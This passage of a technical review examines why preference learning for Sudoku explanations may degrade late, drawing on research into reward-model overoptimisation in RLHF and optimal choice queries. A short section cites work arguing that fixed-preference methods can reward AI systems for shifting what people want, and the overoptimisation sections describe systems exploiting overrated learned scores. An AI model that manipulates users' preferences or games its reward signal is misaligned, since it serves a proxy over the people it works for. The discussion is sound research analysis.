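| 75% | 60% | 22% |

Random clicking weakens the evidence for A but never reverses it. An ideal learner would need more answers, and the Choice Perceptron would collect more noise, but each answer would still push the weights in the right direction on average. But a shortcut reverses the evidence once the person uses it on about 43 per cent of the questions, and asking more questions then moves the weights further in the wrong direction.

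It seems unlikely that the main cause in the Sudoku study was tired participants picking the shorter explanation, although they may have used other shortcuts. If they had picked this way, the learned function should have come to resemble the rule of choosing the smallest explanation. The two explanations in each test would then have been the same more often, and more people should have reported no preference. Instead, the share reporting no preference fell from 22 to 19 per cent between the last two tests of the Choice Perceptron.

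Survey researchers use the term satisficing for giving an acceptable answer with little effort. In *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* (2018), Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues measured how quickly it sets in by asking people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Survey Sampling International to complete as many as 30 choice tasks each. Satisficing increased by a detectable but limited amount, and they describe conjoint surveys as surprisingly robust. In 2012, Stephane Hess, David Hensher and Andrew Daly reached a similar view of choice experiments, which are common in transport research. They found no clear tendency for answers to become less consistent over the course of a survey and suggested that concerns about fatigue may be overstated.

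These results would allow longer preference surveys than are typical in practice. According to Vayanos and colleagues, such surveys usually ask about 10 questions to avoid tiring people.

The survey results are fairly reassuring for a system that asks up to 50 questions and does nothing else, since thirty tasks did limited damage and twenty more probably wouldn't ruin the data. The Sudoku participants, however, labelled about 400 pairs. Under either method, they had judged at least 142 pairs by the end of the test at 30 answers and at least 218 by the end of the test at 50. Both counts are far beyond the range that Bansak and colleagues studied, so we can't tell from their findings whether the participants were tired.

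Survey tasks also differ from late elicitation questions because an adaptive system tends to ask harder questions as it learns. Hui and Boutilier, in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, note that people generally find it harder to answer with confidence as questions narrow the range of their utility. In Hauser and Toubia's laptop-bag study, the group given adaptive questions also made more random errors than the group given fixed ones. Errors may therefore rise late in a session because the questions get harder, not because the person is tired. A break would help with fatigue but not with choosing between two near-duplicate options.

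### Preferences that form or change during the questions

A utility model assumes that a person's true weights exist before anyone asks about them. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on this with gambling experiments published in 1971. They offered people one bet with a high chance of a modest win and another with a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If people were looking up a stored preference, choosing and pricing should have produced the same ranking. Slovic and others concluded that people partly construct their preferences while they answer, and that the form of the question affects the result.

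Nearly everyone prefers a short, clear explanation to a long, confusing one, however the question is put, so preferences aren't arbitrary. But few people start out knowing how many extra facts they would accept in a Sudoku explanation to avoid one more constraint. They may work this out during the first few comparisons, so that their early answers reflect a less settled preference than their later ones. If so, later answers should get more weight, which favours the Choice Perceptron's constant step over steps that shrink with time.

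A person's "true" preference could be what they say before trying the options, what they say after using them, or whatever stays the same across different ways of asking. Hui and Boutilier compared the first two for a toolbar that suggested text styles in PowerPoint. Thirteen people judged the options from descriptions and screenshots, while eight others completed ten small tasks with each option before choosing between them. Hui and Boutilier argue that trying the options showed more accurately how people weigh the toolbar's benefits against its drawbacks, although the procedure was much slower. The groups were small and consisted of different people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

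The Sudoku study avoided part of this problem because participants read actual explanations both when they taught the system and when they judged it. It measured alignment against what a person preferred during the test. This makes sense for a program that has to explain puzzles to someone now, but the person's preferences can change between tests.

If a person's preferences change during the questioning, the learned model can get worse late on even if the learner handles every answer well. Suppose the person's true weight for a feature is 1 for the first 30 questions and then rises to 3. An estimate that averages over all the answers equally is right at question 30. At question 50 it is about (30 × 1 + 20 × 3) / 50 = 1.8, well short of 3. The model still fits the first 30 answers well, but its choices now suit the person less well than they did at question 30.

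Some changes in preferences do less damage than this. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, study personal AI assistants that have to choose between tools, such as several apps for ordering coffee. A small local program learns the user's habits from feedback and makes most of the choices in place of a language model. Their first proof that this helps requires the learned habits to approach the real ones, which they note may not happen when feedback is noisy or preferences drift.

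The assistant also improves on the language model in the long run under a weaker requirement, if the remaining error in the learned habits is less than half the gap between the language model's expected regret and that of a system that knows the habits exactly. With a gap of 0.3, an error just under 0.15 would be small enough. A learner that lags behind a changing person can therefore still be useful if the language model's expected regret is high enough.

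The system may also change a person's preferences itself. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward AI systems for influencing what people want. They compare eight definitions of alignment that allow preferences to change. Each either permits influence that people would object to or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

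An elicitation system can influence a person without being designed to. If it keeps showing explanations of one type, the person gets practice with that type and may come to find it easier. Measured alignment would then rise because the person's preferences have moved closer to the model. The Choice Perceptron's measured alignment fell, so this influence could have hidden part of the decline but not caused it. It could also have made MACHOP's results look better than its learning alone would justify.

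### Telling a changed person from a worse model

A fall in alignment looks the same whether the weights get worse, the person gets careless or their taste changes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could test all the saved weights at the end, as suggested earlier, and also repeat some of the early questions.

| Explanation | Early questions asked again at the end | Weights from 30 and 50 answers, compared at the end |
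|---|---|---|
| The model became worse | About as many changed answers as for repeats early in the session | The weights from 30 answers do better |
| The person became careless | More changed answers, in no consistent direction | The difference between the two sets shrinks |
| The person's taste changed | More changed answers, mostly in the same direction | The weights from 50 answers do as well or better |

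Comparing the two sets of weights gives the more decisive evidence. If people still prefer the explanations from the earlier weights at the end of the session, a change in taste cannot easily explain the decline, because the later weights include more recent answers. The repeated questions would help show whether careless answers contributed.

Some answers will change even if nothing has happened to the person. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who picks the better option 88 per cent of the time gives the same answer twice in only 79 per cent of cases. For a pair with a utility gap of 1, the figure is 61 per cent. Researchers therefore need a baseline rate of changed answers, which they can get by repeating some questions after a few minutes.

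This would take few extra questions. If thirty people each answered ten such repeats early and ten at the end, and the normal agreement rate was 79 per cent, the study could detect a fall in agreement of about 7 percentage points, assuming the repeats are independent. Drawing both sets from pairs with similar utility gaps would avoid mistaking the effect of harder questions for fatigue.

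## When a learned score is optimised too hard: evidence from reward models

A system that picks the option with the highest learned score tends to pick one it overrates, even when the person's preferences are stable and the model has all the right features. Each learned score is the option's true value plus some error. An option can come first because it is good or because its score is too high, and the more options the system compares, the more likely one of them is to have a large error in its favour.

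The table shows this for three invented cases, in which higher values are better. In the first, every option has a true value of 0, and the learned score adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. In the second, the true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. The third is the same as the second, except that one option in a hundred has a true value of −2 and a learned score higher than any ordinary option's.

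| Options compared | Equal true values: learned score of the winner | Varying true values: true value of the winner | One in a hundred badly overrated: true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | −0.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | −2.00 |

When the true values are equal, the winner's whole score is error, and this error grows with the number of options. It does no harm, because any other choice would have been just as good. When the true values vary, a wider search does help the person, but by less than the scores suggest. The winner among 100 options has an average learned score of 3.55, and only half of that is real. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions around zero, the real share of a score is

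variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors)

Searching through more options does harm only in the last column. The chance of including a badly overrated option rises from about 10 per cent with ten options to 63 per cent with a hundred.

A learner that estimates the size of its errors can correct for them. If the errors have the same variance as the true values, the correction halves every score, which removes the overestimate but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose the true values have a variance of 1, and one option scores 3 with an error variance of 3, while another scores 2 with an error variance of 1. The corrected scores are 0.75 and 1, so the option with the lower learned score is the better choice. The Choice Perceptron can't make this correction because it doesn't track the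 uncertainty in its weights.

The errors in a linear utility function all come from the same few weights, so they are not independent. If the learned penalty per fact is 0.2 too low, the total penalty is 0.8 too low for a Sudoku explanation with 4 facts and 4 too low for one with 20. The largest errors therefore tend to affect options with unusually high feature values, and a solver that searches all the valid explanations will find those options if they exist.

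### Gold models and the overoptimisation curve

Developers of language models ran into this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they train a reward model on people's comparisons and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the learned score almost always rises during this training, while true quality improves for a time and then often gets worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target.

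Tracing the whole curve with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a fixed 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised responses for a proxy's score and measured their quality with the gold model.

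They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases, d measures how far the system is from the original language model. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.18 for 10 responses and 2.43 for 1,000.

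The gold reward followed a different formula for each method:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the reward model. A larger α raises the curve, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the other curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward under best-of-n is 0.83 with 10 responses, peaks at 1.00 with about 147, and falls to 0.66 with 60,000.

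Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is much better evidence for the formula than a fit made after seeing all the results. They also found that larger reward models led to less overoptimisation, but using a larger language model barely changed the distance at which performance peaked. The penalty on distance that developers commonly add during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

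Normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy score, as in the third column of the table. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, even in answers that are far too long. The model in the previous section's text-length example went wrong in much the same way.

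These experiments used GPT-3 models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve.

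### Searching harder and asking more

These curves show what happens when a system optimises harder against a fixed reward model. The Sudoku result comes from changing the number of answers instead. The solver returned the explanation with the lowest learned cost after both 30 and 50 answers, so it optimised equally hard each time and only the weights changed.

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons and found that more comparisons led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. Reward models of every size did barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and all improved beyond that. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, whereas training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

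This is evidence against simply equating the late decline with overoptimisation. The two are related, and Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the target is the score on a limited sample. But if the Sudoku model had behaved like their reward models, we would expect people to have liked its explanations more after 50 answers than after 30.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied both variables together. They imagine a large collection of responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A share p of them suits any given prompt. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the system may use, then

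average gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from the data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give the system no information about the rest. Even with the exact reward of every compared response, the system could do no better than pick the best of them. The best of n random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is, on average, at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean, so each further comparison helps less than the one before. The other limit applies because a system that has to stay close to its starting distribution can't always return the response it scores highest.

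In the experiments, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from them. For each reward model, best-of-n sampling drew up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The highest gold reward it reached at any n closely followed a curve that rises with √log M (R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model), though a curve in log M fit almost as well (0.990). The upward trend persisted when random errors changed a third of the labels.

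The peak rises slowly as comparisons are added. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40 per cent. A real system would also do worse than the peak, because the researchers used the gold rewards to decide how many responses to draw, and a developer without a gold model could easily draw too many.

These studies don't show that adaptive questioning is harmless, however. Gao and colleagues compared responses from the starting language model, and the theory of Aouad and colleagues assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose the pairs. They list adaptive collection and human preferences as subjects for future work. The Choice Perceptron's later questions depend on the user's earlier answers, so collecting more answers also changes the kind of data it learns from.

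A follow-up to the Sudoku study could separate the two variables. Using the weights from 50 answers, the program could pick the best of 5 randomly drawn valid explanations in some steps and the best of all valid explanations in others. If people preferred the results of the smaller search, the full search would be optimising too hard, given the quality of the weights. Repeating the test with the weights from 30 answers would show whether the problem grew with more questions.

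### New comparisons from the latest model

Iterated RLHF is the closest parallel to elicitation. In each round, people or a gold model compare responses from the latest language model, and developers retrain the reward model on these comparisons and optimise the language model against it again. As in elicitation, the options the system currently scores highest determine the next comparisons, though some methods also deliberately explore other options.

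Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the final gold reward is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Fresh comparisons therefore add βd log k to the result, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. They didn't test this prediction and expected it to fail when the rounds become very short.

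*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment with four such rounds. In each round, the latest language model (410 million parameters) wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model (7 billion parameters) judged them. A new reward model (70 million parameters) then learned from the judgements. The researchers repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

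Gold reward generally rose from round to round, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds. In the first round, it dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances if each round started again from the original language model. A small amount of overoptimisation remained in every version. How well the process worked depended on what the researchers carried over from one round to the next:

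| Carried over | Best result | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Pooling all rounds | Using only the latest round, or a sample of constant size from all rounds, improved on round 1 but gave lower gold rewards than pooling |
| Reward models | Little difference with 70 million parameters | With 160 million parameters, combining the scores of all rounds' models came close to pooling the comparisons |
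| Language model | Restarting from the original each time | Continuing from the latest one left the average gold reward at or below zero in rounds 3 and 4 |

The version that used only the latest comparisons is the most relevant to exploitation. Every reward model in it was trained on 1,000 comparisons, so only the source of the responses changed. It still did better than a single round, so comparisons between the system's own recent outputs were useful in themselves. This is evidence against the idea that questions about current favourites always make a model worse.

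Pooling worked better still, but it also provided four times as much data by the last round, so its advantage doesn't show that old comparisons are especially valuable. In elicitation, the equivalent of pooling is refitting the weights to all the answers, which the Choice Perceptron doesn't do.

Iteration can go badly wrong when training continues from the latest language model. With comparisons sampled the same way, gold reward improved every round if the language model started afresh. Wolf and colleagues link the failure to a loss of variety in the responses after long optimisation. A blend of the original and latest language models improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. Elicitation has no exact counterpart, because the solver starts each search from scratch and only the weights carry over.

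### A case in which retraining made things worse

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, found a pattern much closer to the Sudoku result. In their simulation, a system searched for the best point in a ten-dimensional space, guided by a small neural network that learned the utility of the points the system tried. Each of the 4,000 rounds added 5 new points to the network's training data, which never held more than 50, so a point dropped out after about ten rounds.

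The system first moved towards the best point, then drifted away from it. The network learned from exact utilities that never changed, so noisy answers or a change in taste can't have caused the drift. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the system exploits points the network overrates, and that retraining on those points can reinforce the same errors. They found this particularly likely when the network was too small to represent the true utility, a form of misspecification. Larger networks could do substantially better.

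One remedy is to adjust the system's target to allow for the effect its choices will have on the network. The adjustment lowers a point's score if the network overrates the point and training on it would change that score a lot. In this simulation, the system then converged on the best point, but the adjustment used the true utility, which a real system wouldn't have.

Another proposed version needs only the network's own scores. In its simplest form, it adds to each score a multiple of that score's latest change. If a response's score fell from 5 to 4 in the last update, the system lowers it further, on the assumption that the network is still correcting an overestimate. A variant for pairwise comparisons uses the same idea.

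They tried both versions on a 1-billion-parameter language model over 500 rounds, and another language model judged its answers to 817 questions. Leaving out ties, the version that used the true preferences won 63 per cent of the comparisons with standard training. The version without them won 55 per cent, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. These results show that the adjustment helped, but the comparison covers only the final models, so it doesn't show whether standard training got worse as the rounds went on.

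The simulation and the four-round experiment don't necessarily conflict. Wolf and colleagues did best when they kept all the comparisons and restarted the language model, while the simulated system discarded old data and continued from its latest position. The Choice Perceptron is between the two. Its weights reflect every earlier answer, but they can't be checked against those answers.

### When a model's own outputs help

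The value of fresh comparisons also depends on how good the model already is. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three language models for two rounds with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Each round used comparisons either between the model's own responses or between responses from a fixed set taken from other sources. A separate model labelled both kinds of comparison. The table shows the percentage of the trained models' responses that beat reference answers, corrected for length.

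| Language model | Start | One round, fixed set | One round, own responses | Fixed set, then own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 40.6 |
| Zephyr | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 33.3 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

Llama-3 gained more from its own responses from the start. Zephyr's own responses helped it a lot, but only after it had seen the fixed set. Phi-2 got worse with its own responses, whether or not it had seen the fixed set. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied responses early in training and high-quality ones later. Dragone and colleagues similarly advise exploring early and exploiting once the estimate is good.

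In one order, Phi-2's score rose slightly and then fell, from 5.8 to 6.0 to 4.9. This is a weak parallel to the Sudoku result, because the rise was tiny and the fall followed a change in the source of the responses. Still, it suggests that comparisons between a model's own outputs can do harm if the model starts using them before it is good enough. The Choice Perceptron moves towards exploitation on a fixed schedule, so it could have the same problem if it has learned a person's preferences badly by then.

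*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that updating the reward model during reinforcement learning, using feedback from the language model, raised the reward model's accuracy by 5.1 and 6.3 per cent in two tests, compared with a frozen one. The resulting language models also did better.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat system in public use whose developers added new batches of comparisons to the reward model's training data between September and December 2024. On test data from the whole period, the reward model's accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent for one type of chat and from 57 to 65 per cent for another. Part of this rise is expected because the last reward model had trained on batches from the whole period and the first had not. Adding new batches did little to improve predictions for earlier ones, but the developers don't report that it made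 those predictions worse.

### How far the parallel goes

Reward models usually learn from many people, whose individual slips and unusual tastes partly cancel out. The Sudoku program learned from one person at a time, and if the only user gets tired, every later answer is less reliable. Iterated RLHF also collects hundreds or thousands of comparisons before it retrains the reward model, whereas the Choice Perceptron changes its weights after each answer, so it can choose the next question based on a single mistake.

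As with the simulated robots in the previous section, the Sudoku program can go wrong in fewer ways because it has only twelve weights and can give only valid explanations. A neural network can give a very high score to one strange response and still score ordinary ones well, whereas a linear function can't overrate one Sudoku explanation without also overrating others with similar features. A collapse like the one in the last column of the first table therefore seems less likely in Sudoku. But twelve weights don't need thousands of answers to become useful, so we can infer little from the threshold of 2,000 comparisons about a session with 50 questions.

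Most of this evidence comes from simulated judges, so fatigue and changing tastes can't explain a fall in gold reward. But the gold and proxy models are usually both language models and may share errors that people would notice. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their results might not carry over to people. Their setup also leaves out the gap between the answers people give and what they want, which is another source of overoptimisation. This gap may be smaller in the Sudoku study than in most RLHF, because the people who answered the questions also judged the explanations.

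## Choosing the next question: exploration, exploitation and whether they conflict

Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) prove in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* that, for a system that tracks its own uncertainty, the best set of options to recommend is also the best set to ask about. Such a system doesn't have to choose between showing good options and asking informative questions. In many other systems these aims do differ, as Foschini and colleagues assumed when they blamed the late decline on too much exploitation.

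### Why the best recommendation can be the best question

The result applies to a system that has a belief, meaning a probability for every utility function the person might have. Suppose a shop sells five laptops and thinks a customer is 60 per cent likely to want one for travelling and 40 per cent likely to want one for editing video.

| Laptop | Utility to a traveller | Utility to a video editor | Expected utility |
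|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 5.8 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 5.4 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| E | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |

If the shop could show only one laptop, it would show A. If it shows two, it can value the pair in two ways. The expected utility of selection (EUS) treats the pair S as a recommendation, and averages the utility of whichever option the person picks:

EUS(S) = Σ P(person picks x) · EU(x, given that pick)

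The expected posterior utility (EPU) treats the pair as a question. It averages the utility of the best option the shop could recommend once it has the answer, even if that option was not in the pair:

EPU(S) = Σ P(person picks x) · max_y EU(y, given that pick)

The expected value of information (EVOI) is the EPU minus the expected utility of the best recommendation without asking, which is 6.8 here. If the customer makes no mistakes, three of the possible pairs have these values:

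| Pair | EUS | EPU | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0 |
| D and E | 5.0 | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| A and C | 9.6 | 9.6 | 2.8 |

Laptops A and B have the highest expected utility, but the shop learns nothing by asking a customer to choose between them, because everyone prefers A. Asking about D and E is useful even though both are poor laptops. A traveller picks D and an editor picks E, so the shop learns whether to recommend A or C. Showing A and C reveals just as much, and the customer can buy one of them immediately.

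The proof generalises the step from D and E to A and C. It starts with any pair and replaces each option with the one the shop would recommend if the person picked it. Asking about the original pair leaves the person with one of the two replacements, while showing the replacements lets the person choose the better one directly. The replacements' EUS is therefore at least as high as the original pair's EPU, so no pair can have a higher EPU than the highest EUS. The pair with the highest EUS has an EPU equal to that maximum, because after any answer the shop can at least recommend what the person just picked.

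Viappiani and Boutilier proved this in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010). The 2011 paper summarises that work and their 2009 version, which doesn't use probabilities. In the 2009 version, the system keeps every utility function that agrees with all the answers and tries to limit the worst possible regret. It doesn't allow for mistaken answers, so a single one can permanently rule out the person's true utility function.

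### Mistakes and short-sightedness

The version with probabilities allows for mistakes. If the person picks each inferior option with the same small probability regardless of how bad it is, the result still holds for sets up to a given size. The result holds only approximately under the Bradley-Terry model, in which people make fewer mistakes when the options differ more. Asking someone to choose between two poor but very different laptops can therefore be slightly better than asking about two good ones.

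Choosing a pair as if people never erred is a close approximation. If two options differ in utility by g, the person picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(g)) and loses g, so the average loss is g/(1 + exp(g)). This loss is largest when g is about 1.3, and even then it is no more than 0.28, because a mistake loses little when the gap is small and becomes unlikely as the gap grows. A pair chosen this way is therefore within 0.28 of the best possible question, or about 3 per cent of the 9.6 in the example.

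A more serious limit is that EVOI looks only one question ahead. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) points out that two questions can be valuable together even when neither is worth asking alone. For example, a hotel holiday is worth 6 to everyone, and a camping trip is worth 10 to people who like both tents and walking and 0 to everyone else. A person likes each with an independent probability of 0.5. After one "yes", the camping trip is worth 5 on average, so the system still recommends the hotel, and each question on its own has an EVOI of zero. Asking both raises the expected utility from 6 to 7. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) describes the one-step rule as a simpler substitute for planning the whole sequence. The theorem also covers only questions in which the person picks an option. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive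 Recommendation* (2023) notes that it applies to queries about items without attributes, so it doesn't cover asking which of several films is the funniest.

The theorem's main practical benefit is speed. With 187 options, Viappiani and Boutilier needed 1,815 seconds to find the set with the highest EPU and 405 seconds to find the one with the highest EUS. With 506 options, the first search took two weeks and the second took two days. Building the set one option at a time took about a second, and according to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), a set built this way is guaranteed to have at least 63 per cent of the highest possible EUS if people make no mistakes. Repeating the replacement step from the proof until the set stopped changing took 0.05 seconds for 506 options. This method has no such guarantee, but *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation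 Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (2020) reports that it finds near-optimal sets in practice.

### Why this doesn't rescue the Choice Perceptron

This doesn't justify showing the top two options from a single estimate. The shop pairs A with C because it isn't sure what the customer wants. If it took for granted that the customer was a traveller, every pair containing A would have an EUS of 10 and every question would have an EVOI of zero. It would have no reason to show C rather than B, and showing the top two options would pair A with B.

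The Choice Perceptron is in this position because it doesn't track its uncertainty. It has to rely on distance to make the second option different, and two options can be far apart on features for which the user's preferences are already well estimated. Always showing the current favourite can also be a mistake. If the shop had a sixth laptop worth 7 to both kinds of customer, it would have the highest expected utility, but A and C would still be the best pair to show.

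A system with a belief also doesn't need a schedule for exploration. Suppose later answers make the shop 98 per cent sure that the customer is a traveller. A and C are still the best pair, but their EUS is now 9.98 against 9.84 for A and B, an advantage of only 0.14. Exploration matters less here because evidence has accumulated, whereas in the Choice Perceptron it matters less after a certain number of rounds, even if the system learned nothing from them.

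The problem comes from exploiting one guess as if it were certain, so "excessive exploitation" is a slightly misleading diagnosis. Exploiting a well-founded belief would have produced varied questions.

Keeping a full belief over the weights would be hard in Sudoku, though. In the user study, the Choice Perceptron took about a second to produce a pair, which requires two searches. Finding the best explanation under each of 100 possible sets of weights would therefore take roughly a minute per question, unless the program reused some of its work.

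### How MACHOP picks the second option

MACHOP is a cheaper compromise. It keeps one set of weights, like the Choice Perceptron, and adds two counts for each feature. The first option is still the one with the lowest learned cost. The second has to be better than the first on at least one feature, and it minimizes

(1 − γ)·f_w(y) − γ·Σ uᵢ·|φᵢ(y₁) − φᵢ(y)|

This is the Choice Perceptron's formula with a weight uᵢ on each feature's contribution to the distance:

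uᵢ = qᵢ + 2√(log|Q| / Nᵢ)

|Q| is the number of questions so far, and Nᵢ is the number in which the two explanations differed on feature i. The share of those Nᵢ questions in which the person chose the explanation with less of the feature is qᵢ. A high qᵢ suggests that the feature matters to the person. The second term is a bonus for features that the questions have rarely tested.

Here are two features after 30 questions, with invented counts:

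| | Adjacent facts | Distant row constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in which the explanations differed (Nᵢ) | 25 | 2 |
| Times the person chose the one with less | 15 | 1 |
| Importance (qᵢ) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Bonus | 0.74 | 2.61 |
| Weight (uᵢ) | 1.34 | 3.11 |

A difference in distant row constraints counts 2.3 times as much as an equal difference in adjacent facts, although the person seems to care slightly less about the constraints. If the explanations had never differed on a feature, its weight would be infinite, so the next question would test that feature if possible. This addresses the problem in the earlier example, where the system chose among options E, F and G and stopped testing the third feature.

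Foschini and colleagues adapted the formula from multi-armed bandits, problems in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. There, Nᵢ counts the pulls of a machine and qᵢ is its average payout. The analogy is loose because a gambler wants to keep pulling the machine that pays best, while a feature that clearly matters may need no further questions. This makes little difference over 50 questions, because qᵢ can't exceed 1 and the bonus stays above 1 until a feature has differed in about 16 of them. The weights therefore depend mostly on how often the questions have tested each feature.

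MACHOP still follows the 1/t schedule. In round 31 of the example, the second explanation's learned cost can be about 0.10 higher for each unit of difference in distant row constraints and 0.045 higher for each unit in adjacent facts. With the same weights, these limits would have been 0.78 and 0.34 in round 5. So MACHOP also explores much less in later rounds, except when it finds a feature that no question has tested.

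The simulations tested the weighting separately from MACHOP's other changes. They also included a version that weighted the distance by the learned weights instead of uᵢ, and so concentrated on features already estimated to be important.

| Version | Sudoku: average relative regret | Logic grids: average relative regret |
|---|---|---|
| Choice Perceptron | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| With the rule against obvious questions and local normalisation | about 0.7 | about 1.6 |
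| The same, with distance weighted by learned weights | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| The same, with distance weighted by uᵢ (MACHOP) | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The values in the second row follow from the reported reduction of about 40 per cent. Most of the improvement on both Sudoku and logic grids came before the new weighting, although each change's share might differ if the changes were made in another order. The learned weights helped only on Sudoku, so asking about features that merely look important is not reliable.

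On logic grids, the bonus for neglected features seems mainly to prevent very bad results. Median regret was slightly higher with MACHOP (0.58) than with the learned weights (0.51), but the worst regret was 3.8, compared with 25.7 for the learned weights. This is consistent with the user study, where the Choice Perceptron did very badly for a minority of people and MACHOP did not.

Language-model researchers have proposed a similar rule against obvious questions. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (2026) studies how to reserve expensive queries for pairs in which each response is Pareto-optimal among its candidates, meaning that no other candidate dominates it given the information already available about the user. Collecting M such comparisons takes M queries plus a number that grows only with the square of log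 M, so the share of wasted queries approaches zero as M grows. The paper does not claim that the remaining comparisons are all equally informative.

### Posterior sampling, dueling bandits and other ways to track uncertainty

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, explores through random draws. The system draws one utility function from its belief and shows the best option under it, then draws again to choose the second option. With the shop's original belief, two draws produce A and C 48 per cent of the time and the same laptop twice otherwise. At 98 per cent certainty, they produce A and C only 4 per cent of the time. Exploration again fades as evidence builds up, and the system never has to calculate the value of a question.

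Some recommenders combine sampling with expected value of information (EVOI). The recommender in *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)* (2025) asks a question if the question's EVOI is high enough. Otherwise, it samples one possible description of the user from its belief distribution and recommends the items that score best under that description, so its recommendations also explore a little.

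Dueling bandits are the version of the slot-machine problem in which the system learns only which of two options won. They look almost identical to preference elicitation, but Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, explain that the goals differ. A bandit algorithm receives a reward in every round and tries to keep total regret low over a long run. In elicitation, the questions carry no reward, and the aim is a good final recommendation after as few questions as possible. Keeping total regret low is a reason to stop testing doubtful options, because each test can add to the regret. That reason is weak in the Sudoku study, where only the explanations produced by the learned weights counted.

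Escamocher and colleagues also propose a method that tracks uncertainty without a full belief. It draws many possible sets of weights at the start and counts how many of the person's answers each one contradicts. It keeps the sets with the fewest contradictions, or within a small margin of the fewest, and asks questions until one option is best under every set it has kept.

Suppose the person answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time. If a wrong set of weights disagrees with the true ones on 10 of the questions, it will have on average 8 more contradictions than the true weights, with a standard deviation of 1.9, so the method can almost always tell them apart. If it disagrees on only one question, the average difference is 0.8, and one time in ten the true weights will have more contradictions. More questions therefore help only if the candidates disagree about the answers. A late mistake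 adds one contradiction to the true weights and can't undo what earlier answers established, as it can in the Choice Perceptron.

| Method | What it tracks | Guarantee | Work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
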